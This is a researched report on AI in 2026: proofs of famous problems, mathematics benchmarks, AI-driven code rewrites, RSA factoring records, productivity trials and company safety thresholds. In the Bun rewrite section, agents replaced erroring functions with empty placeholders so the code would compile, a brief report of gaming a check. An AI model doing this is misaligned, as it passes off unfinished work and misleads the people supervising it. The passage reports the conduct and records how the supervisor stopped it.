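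Three of the October papers, none of which had Lean code, were withdrawn within days because of a sign error, and OpenAI repaired fourteen others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal for work at this level, and they are right that human papers often need them. The greater risk is that the papers depend on one another. The release includes a 62-page answer to the famous question of whether any procedure can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. An error in either result would invalidate all the papers that use it.

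The most striking October result, which has a complete formal proof, is that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. The result limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, the error is at most about 10²¹, compared with about 10¹² under the full hypothesis. OpenAI says that this result didn't come from its standard procedure, so the three-hour average is probably a poor guide to the resources it required. Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis followed about six weeks later.

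The importance of the other problems is harder to judge. Leech and colleagues report that the 372 results include apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics. Language models ranked the problems on that list, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), by comparing them in pairs. ProofAtlas says the ranking is not an expert consensus.

### Thirty-two of the hundred most-discussed problems

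*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), published on 2 December, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, which avoids relying on AI's taste or on a company's choice of problems. It found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most resolved in a single year was four.

The count also suggests that AI relies on counterexamples no more than people do, although many suspect that it succeeds mainly by searching enormous numbers of candidates for one. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's October release was similar, at 21%.

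The method has several weaknesses. Frequent mentions show that a problem is well known or belongs to a busy field, not that it is difficult. If the ranking includes mentions from 2026, a problem could rank higher because people wrote about its solution. Freezing the ranking at the end of 2025 would remove that bias. Closely related problems can also be solved together, so 32 resolutions may represent fewer separate breakthroughs. The count also includes work by people with heavy AI assistance, so it measures what mathematicians and AI achieved together.

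The 32% figure is the share of problems resolved, not the share of attempts that succeeded. Several companies and many individuals worked on these problems, making as many attempts as their budgets allowed, and a problem counts as resolved if just one of them succeeded. The main finding would hold even if half of the 32 turned out to be wrong, duplicated or mostly human work, because the other 16 would still be four times the previous record for a year, in half the time.

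### How mathematicians responded

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Tao, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that using famous problems as a benchmark harms mathematics, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The proxy used to work because a person who solved a hard problem nearly always understood something new and could explain it to others, but it fails when nobody has read the proof. *The fall of the theorem economy*, by Bessis, opens with a similar remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston, that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves.

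The October release made the argument more heated. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected short signed responses from mathematicians over the next few days. Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems in group theory on OpenAI's list, and had expected this to happen about a year later. Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his own in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems, which is some evidence that the model was combining human methods in new ways. Henry Wilton accused OpenAI of washing away the structures of the mathematical community for money, and of withholding how it selected problems and how often it failed. The figure of 4,000 partly addresses his complaint about failures, but not the one about selection.

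The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, writing, in a much-mocked sentence, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026) disagreed in *The Mathocalypse* but argued that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better. He expects the new ideas to lead to many kinds of further work once people understand them.

Some mathematicians have changed what they do. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying to solve them because there is no longer any point. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) calls an open problem list "a bullseye painted on your field". Leading figures in formal proof are more hopeful, but in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that rushing to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage.

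None of these critics denies that AI can solve research problems. It is less clear whether AI can also provide the understanding they want, and the Riemann proof is an early test. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide for human readers, written using three AI systems. Two days after the announcement, the guide had reached 265 pages but still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the Lean proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. They also released a version of about 300,000 lines, intended to be easier to read.

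## Controlled tests on research mathematics

Announcements show that AI can solve some open problems in mathematics, but readers can rarely tell from them how often it fails. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, raises four objections to this kind of evidence. Companies announce successes and not failures. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or what the computing cost. Outsiders can't tell how much human mathematicians helped. And the literature may already have contained part or all of the solution. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody compares models on the same problems, so it is unclear when AI first became able to solve them or which model is best.

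In a controlled test, the testers choose the problems in advance, run each model on all of them with the same budget and no human help, and publish every result. This removes every objection except the one about the literature, because a model could still remember an answer from it. The testers therefore also have to choose problems whose answers no model could have seen. Adamczewski and Bloom use unsolved problems, and the First Proof project uses problems whose solutions mathematicians have kept private.

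A model may still succeed by combining published techniques. Few mathematicians would disqualify such a proof, since most human research does the same, but combining known techniques makes originality hard to judge. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes mathematician Peter Sarnak's proposal for a stricter test. An AI system would get only the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture and would have to settle it without outside data or theory. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in 1974 with advanced theory.

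### FrontierMath Erdős

In August 2026, Bloom's website listed 1,217 Erdős problems, of which 652 were open. They range from obscure questions that yield to routine methods to problems central to whole fields, which is partly why Bloom had criticised people for using the list as a benchmark. For FrontierMath Erdős, he picked the open problems that seemed hardest and most interesting to him, each important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he roughly estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

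The benchmark has 68 conjectures covering 65 problems. Three of the conjectures come from one problem, which is to find the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each value is a separate conjecture, so a single discovery could earn three points.

A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Fifty of the formal statements come from Formal Conjectures, an open-source library of open problems in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. A program called Comparator accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the given statement using only Lean's standard axioms. The model has no internet access, but it can use mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers from 2022 or earlier. It gets one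 attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

When Epoch AI announced the benchmark on 1 September, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1) had solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247.

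Astra's score depends on the exact spending limit. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the testing software calculated its costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Astra also solved a third conjecture for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that solution out of the score because it was over the limit. With a $500 limit, Astra would have scored 4%.

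Epoch AI later ran Astra on the same conjectures many more times, less systematically and with larger budgets. Counting the benchmark run, Astra solved the same two conjectures in all ten attempts, always for less than $300. Two solutions against none would normally be weak evidence that one model is better than another, but a rival with similar ability to Astra would probably have solved at least one of these two.

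The extra attempts solved three more conjectures, including the one that had gone over the limit, but less reliably. Two of four attempts at one conjecture succeeded, as did one of three attempts at each of the other two. Epoch AI also made 172 attempts at 56 of the others, and all failed. More attempts therefore helped with a few borderline conjectures, but most seemed well beyond this model. The five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing, or about $44,000 each. At the benchmark's own budget and success rate, a solution costs roughly $10,000.

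One of the five was probably the oldest open Erdős problem, dating from 1931. In a set such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, no two subsets have the same sum. Erdős conjectured that if a set of n positive whole numbers has this property, its largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by constructing sets whose largest member is an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ. It also proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, about which trees a network with many connections must contain. Adamczewski and Bloom call the argument "surprisingly short and elegant".

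The 3% score probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary prose, but Epoch AI notes that a later Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library lacked. A model could find a correct argument and then run out of money while formalizing it.

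By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, or 25%, according to Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release. The 25% includes every success by anyone, using any method and any number of attempts, so it isn't any model's success rate. None of the models that Epoch AI had tested by then could have learned the solutions in training, because their training data ended in June or earlier. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out the conjectures that already had published solutions and compare all models on the rest.

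### Google's runs over longer lists

Google had already run its systems on longer lists of Erdős problems and reported how many they failed to solve. In January, it gave 700 problems to Aletheia, an agent that writes a proof in ordinary language, then checks and revises it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits Aletheia with finding four new solutions on its own, a success rate of 0.6%.

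Google's May run used a different agent, which wrote its proofs in Lean. Its list was the 353 Erdős statements in Formal Conjectures at the time. Some of these statements are whole problems, but others are parts of a problem, or weaker or stronger variants. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements the agent settled came from seven problems, of which it had unambiguously solved only four. Two of the seven are still open.

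The rates rise from 0.6% in January to 2.5% in May and 3% in September, but they don't form a trend because the lists differ in difficulty. Volunteers had chosen the 353 statements by formalizing whatever they liked, while Bloom chose the problems behind the 3% score for their difficulty, so the improvement from 2.5% to 3% is probably bigger than it looks.

### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians began First Proof as an informal experiment. They published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) and kept the answers encrypted for a week while the public and AI companies worked on the problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OpenAI's internal model solved about five, and that most assessors accepted Aletheia's solutions to six.

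This first batch had several of the faults on Tao's list. OpenAI acknowledges in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems, people picked the best of a few attempts. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check and couldn't always tell how much mathematicians had guided the AI.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers ran the AI systems themselves for the second batch. Each system had one 24-hour run with no human input and could use only publicly available models. Thirty referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. The contributors had tried their problems on several leading models beforehand, and none had solved any of the ten within 30 minutes, so the test left out problems that were easy for AI.

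Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one of the four systems. ProofCouncil, a harness built by academics, did best. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that it passed six or seven problems. *ProofCouncil* (2026) counts six, at a cost of about $350 per problem, while First Proof's later comparison implies seven. GPT-5.5 Pro, queried once per problem, solved four of the nine problems that the ProofCouncil team analysed, at a cost of about $12 per problem.

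One system solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that impressed the referees. But three systems solved another problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar question. Several solutions copied the author's terminology and even the labels, without citing the paper. A model can still find the method elsewhere when a solution is kept secret to prevent memorisation.

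### The October results

The third batch has the most recent results. First Proof (2026) tested five systems between 2 and 5 October on ten unpublished problems, each with a human solution of at most 12 pages. Thirty reviewers then met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the anonymous submissions. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports the scores for MerLean and Siege.

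| System | Main models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Several, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Each of the ten problems had a correct solution from at least one system. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and Astra's cost $36, or about $210 and $5 per correct solution. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra, at an extra cost of more than $900 each. That is still cheap compared with a mathematician's time, but First Proof raises the concern that access to computing could become a barrier to basic research.

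A harness doesn't always help. MerLean used Astra and solved fewer problems than Astra alone, but ten problems are too few for a precise comparison. A score of 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

For the first time, a wrong solution could score lower than no solution. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and First Proof counted 0.5 or more as correct. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, a system should submit a solution only when it estimates that the solution is more likely to be right than wrong. Siege declined to answer five problems, scoring zero on each, and got three of the other five right. That record may be more useful to a mathematician who has to check every proof by hand than Siege's second-to-last place suggests.

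ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch, for less money. But the problems were different, and the page limit for human solutions had risen from 8 to 12, so it's hard to say how much of the change came from better AI. If the longer solutions meant harder problems, the systems improved more than the two extra solved problems suggest.

Humanize cost about $2,000 to run, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. The reviewers thought it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. The test covered only one open-weight model in one harness, so we can't tell how much the harness contributed to the failure. Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean also had access to web search, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. First Proof plans to test open-weight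 systems separately in January 2027.

Even the correct solutions often fell short of what a journal would expect. The reviewers considered the citations adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition. In the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues found that the AI systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and hurry over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that didn't contain the result they needed. Tao has the same complaint about AI-written proofs in general. He adds that polishing can make the problem worse, because readers use the places where a human author visibly struggled as cues to slow down.

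### Grading importance in advance

A success rate gives the same credit for a minor result as for a historic one. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes another benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, that tries to separate them. Working mathematicians propose unsolved problems, and an editorial board of Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik reviews them. Each problem goes into one of four tiers before any AI system has solved it:

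| Tier | What a solution would mean |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least two independent teams have worked on the problem, which is at least ten years old, but no large research programme gives it priority |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work were this good |
| Major advance | A typical specialist in a broad field, such as number theory, would try to understand at least the outline |
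| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any field would want to know, and it might be among the best results of the year |

In Epoch AI's pilot version, finding a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular group of symmetries would count as a major advance. Finding an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be undone by passing the string through itself just once would count as a breakthrough.

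Grading the problems in advance makes it harder for people to exaggerate or play down a result after seeing who solved the problem. When the board hesitates between two tiers, it chooses the lower one. The grades are still opinions, but Epoch AI committed to them before it knew which problems AI would solve.

Epoch AI checks the answer to each problem with a separate program, so the benchmark doesn't require Lean. The answer has to be something concrete, such as a polynomial or an algorithm. This excludes most of mathematics, where the usual task is to prove a general statement. A program also can't confirm that an object doesn't exist, so a problem that asks for a nonexistent object can't be solved. Epoch AI guesses that this or a similar flaw affects 10 to 40% of the problems. In July it removed two problems because their programs might have rejected correct answers.

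Epoch AI retires each problem once someone solves it, since later models could look up the answer. For this reason, it doesn't publish percentage scores. Readers can learn, for example, that AI has solved several moderately interesting problems but none that would be a major advance, but they can't use the benchmark to rank two models.

### How a 3% score fits with a wave of famous proofs

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result a week after Epoch AI announced Astra's 3% score. The two results are compatible because OpenAI spent millions of dollars on one problem, using an unreleased model, while Epoch AI allowed Astra $300 for each conjecture.

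The choice of problems matters just as much. Suppose a company tries 500 famous problems and solves 3% of them. It can announce 15 historic results, and the public may never hear about the 485 failures, which a benchmark would include in its score.

| Test in 2026 | Problems | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Aletheia, January | 700 listed as open | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google's Lean agent, May | 353 formal statements | 9 | 2.5% |
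| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős, September | 68 important open conjectures | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI's internal model, October | About 4,000 open problems | About 234 in full | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra on First Proof, October | 10 that humans had solved but not published | 7 | 70% |

The table lists two scores for Astra, 3% and 70%, from tests little more than a month apart. The earlier test used a pre-release version, but the main difference is in the tasks. Every First Proof problem had a human solution of at most 12 pages, and Astra could answer in ordinary prose. Specialists had failed for decades to resolve most of the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures, and Astra had to write its proofs in Lean.

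The number of solved FrontierMath Erdős conjectures rose from 2 to 17 in two months on an unchanged list, so the choice of problems can't explain the increase. Some of it came from Epoch AI's own extra attempts. Spending per attempt may explain less of the rest than one might expect, since a typical result in OpenAI's October release cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, not far from Epoch AI's limit. A stronger model and the freedom to write in prose are likelier explanations. Human guidance is also possible, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its results, according to Leech and colleagues. Running OpenAI's internal model on all 68 conjectures under Epoch AI's rules would help separate these explanations, but only OpenAI can allow that.

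## AI in real work, from single projects to field trials

Epoch AI could give every model the same 68 conjectures and the same budget, but employers usually give a job to AI only once, so nobody finds out how long it would have taken without AI. The most impressive examples of AI at work are such single projects, while the few randomized trials have produced much more modest results.

### Rewriting Bun and Copilot

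In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a popular program for running and packaging JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and the translation took 11 days. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Bun's team kept having to fix memory errors by hand, and that Rust's compiler rejects many such errors automatically.

Sumner wrote the first version of Bun himself and was the only engineer supervising the agents. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. After that, up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth corrected it. At one point the code had about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents split among themselves.

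For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, the agents interfered with one another's files, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. He told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds, which stopped appearing within hours. Willison calls the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and someone who didn't know Bun probably couldn't have supervised it as well.

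The project suited AI because Bun already had a thorough set of tests. They were written in TypeScript, so they could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, about 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. The agents could therefore find most of their own mistakes, and Sumner merged the new code only once every test passed on all six platforms.

The tests missed 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced, which Bun's team has since fixed. One came from a line that looked almost the same in Zig and Rust. The line did some necessary work inside a check, and Rust removes that kind of check, along with anything inside it, from the version that users get. So the feature worked in the developers' version but broke in the released one. But the Rust version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version.

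The AI cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the comparison, but his estimate isn't obviously too high. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take two years because other engineers keep adding features to the original. Bun's rewrite took 11 days, which left little time for new features to delay it.

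Sumner also says he would never have attempted the rewrite without AI. The project therefore produced something that wouldn't otherwise have existed, rather than saving Anthropic three engineers' salaries, so its monetary value is harder to estimate.

GitHub similarly rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that the project produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work with AI agents. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, which is at most 15 cents per line, compared with about 21 cents for Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust. The engineer also estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

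In any rewrite, the old program shows what the new one should do, so agents can compare the two automatically. Most new software has no earlier version to check against. These two projects show that such rewrites are possible, but not how often they succeed, because companies have little reason to publicise rewrites they abandoned.

### The RSA factoring records

The result of a factoring project is even easier to check. An RSA number is the product of two large secret primes, and RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can recover the primes from the product. In 1991, the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge. The factoring record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days.

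| Number | Date | Size | Computing used | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 2020 | 829 bits | About 2,700 core-years | A few months |
| RSA-260 | 3 September 2026 | 862 bits | About 13.5 GPU-years | About three weeks from the first prompt |
| RSA-896 | 19 September 2026 | 896 bits | About 30 GPU-years | 10 days |

*RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that the 2020 computation ran on tens of thousands of machines. A core-year is a year of work by one core of an ordinary processor. A GPU, the type of chip used to train AI, does far more work in the same time, so the first row's computing figure is not directly comparable with the other two.

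Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260 using its coding agent, Devin. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 with Claude and gives both primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). In each case the agent adapted existing software to run on GPUs. *CUDA-MPQS* (2026) notes that Weis's version came from CADO-NFS, the open-source program used to set the 2020 record, and ran on up to 2,048 GPUs.

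The RSA-260 run would have cost about $400,000 at market prices, according to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026). At the same price per GPU-year, the RSA-896 run would have cost about $900,000. The companies paid much less because both runs used idle machines, although chips use more electricity when busy than when idle.

Both runs used the number field sieve, the algorithm behind the 2020 record, rather than a better method found by AI. The standard formula for its running time predicts that an 896-bit number takes about 2.6 times as much work as an 862-bit one, and the second run used about 2.2 times as many GPU-years as the first. The paper that gives the $400,000 figure credits AI with the engineering and estimates that AI made the work four to eight times faster. If so, the three weeks spent on RSA-260 would have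 been three to six months without AI.

The same paper estimates that factoring a 1,024-bit number would now cost about $30 million. The 2,048-bit keys in common use remain far out of reach of ordinary computers, a point Ivezic (2026) also stresses in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

An agent working on such software can test each part on smaller numbers whose factors it already knows, and anyone can confirm its result with a single division. But the factors don't show who or what found them. When Lu announced his factors, he said, perhaps as a joke, that he had used nothing more than "good old paper and pencil", Scientific American reported. The evidence for AI's contribution is what two employees of companies that sell AI agents later said about their own work.

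### How often OpenAI's agents finish research tasks

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks employees gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates by type of task ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

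OpenAI counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it without help. This standard is stricter than usefulness, since an agent that does most of a task but needs one correction fails. The 46% is less exact than a score on an automatically graded benchmark, because research tasks rarely have an answer key, so someone has to judge whether each result is good enough, and because the length of each task is also an estimate.

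Employees also choose which tasks to hand over, and their choices can change the rate even if the agents stay the same. Suppose they gave agents only the two types of task above. The overall rate would be 46% if about 39% of the tasks were monitoring, and 57% if that share rose to 60%. Their choices can also lower the rate, since people tend to hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents. Comparing only tasks of similar length reduces this bias, but two three-hour tasks can differ a lot in difficulty.

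At this success rate, the 50% time horizon on OpenAI's own tasks would be two or three hours. Recent models reached a working week on METR's tasks, which is 13 to 20 times as long.

A success rate of 46% doesn't mean that researchers save 46% of their time. Suppose a task takes h hours by hand, an agent succeeds with probability p, and the researcher spends d hours giving instructions and checking the result. If the researcher has to redo every failed task from the beginning, delegating takes on average

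d + (1 − p)h

hours. Delegating saves time only if p is greater than d/h. For a three-hour task with 45 minutes of instructing and checking, the agent has to succeed more than 25% of the time.

| Success rate | Average time for a three-hour task | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 hours | None |
| 46% | 2 hours 22 minutes | 21% |
| 79% | 1 hour 23 minutes | 54% |

The 45 minutes is an assumption, and a failed attempt often produces something useful. Even so, the calculation suggests that agents could help a great deal with monitoring but hardly at all with writing serving code. They are also expensive to use. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

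Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly set two goals in October 2025: an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026, and an AI researcher that could carry out larger projects on its own by March 2028.

"Intern" is a loose standard, since interns vary widely and work under supervision. An assistant that finishes nearly half of its half-day tasks without help could reasonably count as an intern. It would still be far from the 2028 goal, because a larger project consists of many such tasks, and several usually have to succeed in a row.

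### What scientists report

OpenAI's researchers work on AI all day and have almost unlimited access to it. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Nearly half used AI every day, and they reported that it saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week.

Seven hours is more than a sixth of a 40-hour week, but the scientists didn't report a matching increase in finished research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, later stages such as testing and checking become the bottleneck.

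Suppose a project needs four weeks of reading and analysis and six weeks of experiments. If AI halves the reading and analysis time, the project takes eight weeks, so the scientist can do 25% more projects in a year. Even if AI made that work instantaneous, the experiments would still take six weeks. A scientist who comes up with ideas twice as fast but can't run experiments any faster will accumulate untested ideas.

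The backlog result is more convincing than the seven hours saved. Both are self-reports, but the backlog result doesn't make AI look good, even though Google and Google DeepMind, which sell AI, carried out the study with MIT FutureTech. To report the hours saved, scientists had to guess how long their work would have taken without AI. Surveys of staff at AI companies, including Anthropic, rely on the same kind of guess, which can be badly wrong.

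### METR's trials with software developers

METR tested this guess in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on the study's open-source projects for an average of about five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. On those tasks, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time.

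Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster before they started, and after finishing they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. At these rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take 2 hours 23 minutes with it, but the developer would remember it taking 1 hour 36 minutes.

This trial is stronger evidence than any of the surveys because random assignment meant that the tasks done with and without AI differed only by chance. But it tested a few unusually experienced people on large projects they knew very well, with tools that are now far out of date, so it is weak evidence of how much AI helps developers today. It is still useful evidence that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI is saving them time.

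METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, though the returning developers' result points to a real improvement since early 2025.

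METR considered its new data unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered.

A trial can miss most of a speedup if developers hold back tasks where AI helps. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI would then cut the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer keeps four of those five out of the trial, only six tasks remain. AI cuts their total from 12 hours to 11, so the measured saving is 8%.

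METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only weak evidence of the size of the increase. A trial needs people willing to work without AI, and they become harder to find as AI becomes more useful.

### Why benchmark gains, working speed and impressions differ

The models in METR's first trial were improving quickly on benchmarks while they slowed developers down. The two findings are compatible because benchmarks measure only p, the chance that the model succeeds. The time saved also depends on how quickly the person could do the task by hand and how long it takes to check the model's work.

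METR's time horizons use the working times of people who are new to a project. Suppose a task takes a newcomer three hours and an experienced developer one hour. Either can spend 45 minutes instructing a model and checking its work, but must do the task by hand if the model fails. The newcomer saves time on average if the model succeeds more than 25% of the time, while the expert needs it to succeed more than 75% of the time. If a better model raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, the expert's average time falls from 81 minutes to 69. That is still slower than working by hand, even though a gain of 20 percentage points would be large on a benchmark.

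Checking an AI's work takes longer when no program can do it. On a benchmark, code only has to pass the tests, but a project's maintainer may also want it to be readable, well documented and consistent with the rest of the project. In the 2025 trial, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and often had to tidy up the ones they kept. Sumner could rely on more than a million automatic checks, but most developers have nothing similar for their own tasks.

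People may feel faster with AI because the work is easier. Recordings from the 2025 trial showed that, with AI, developers spent less time writing code and searching for information, but more time writing prompts, waiting and reviewing output. Waiting takes little effort and is easy to forget. A developer may reasonably prefer the easier way of working even if a task takes two and a half hours instead of two, so that preference is not evidence of higher output.

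Measured speed can also be misleading, particularly when one person runs several agents at once. Suppose a developer gives agents three tasks that would each take an hour by hand, and all three are finished after 90 minutes. Timed separately, each task would appear to take 50% longer with AI, even though the developer completed three hours of work in half that time.

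## Thresholds that AI developers set for themselves

A field trial takes months, but a company may have only weeks to decide whether a new model is safe to release. It therefore tests the model and compares the results with thresholds already published in its safety framework. In most of the well-known cases where a company announced that it was applying the safeguards for a threshold, it had concluded only that it could no longer rule out that the model had reached that threshold.

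### From a harm to a safeguard

A framework starts from a way a model could contribute to a disaster. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how developers do this for cyberattacks. They list the likely attackers, set out the steps of an attack, and look for the steps where those attackers currently get stuck. A model reaches the capability threshold if it would get the attackers past those steps.

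In one of OpenAI's biology scenarios, a novice creates a known biological threat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggests that a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives them meaningful help, and the company mostly tests whether models can find out why a laboratory procedure went wrong. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, OpenAI has to tighten security if a model reaches the threshold, and add safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use the model.

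Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires similar safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. They include programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who find ways around the screening, and stronger security for the model.

The weakest part of this reasoning is usually the step from test results to real ability. OpenAI's threshold is about novices in a laboratory, but its tests compare a model's written answers with those of experts. A model could outscore the experts on these tests and still be of little use to a novice in the laboratory. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory trials, like the one with 153 participants, might change its conclusion.

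### How three companies word their thresholds

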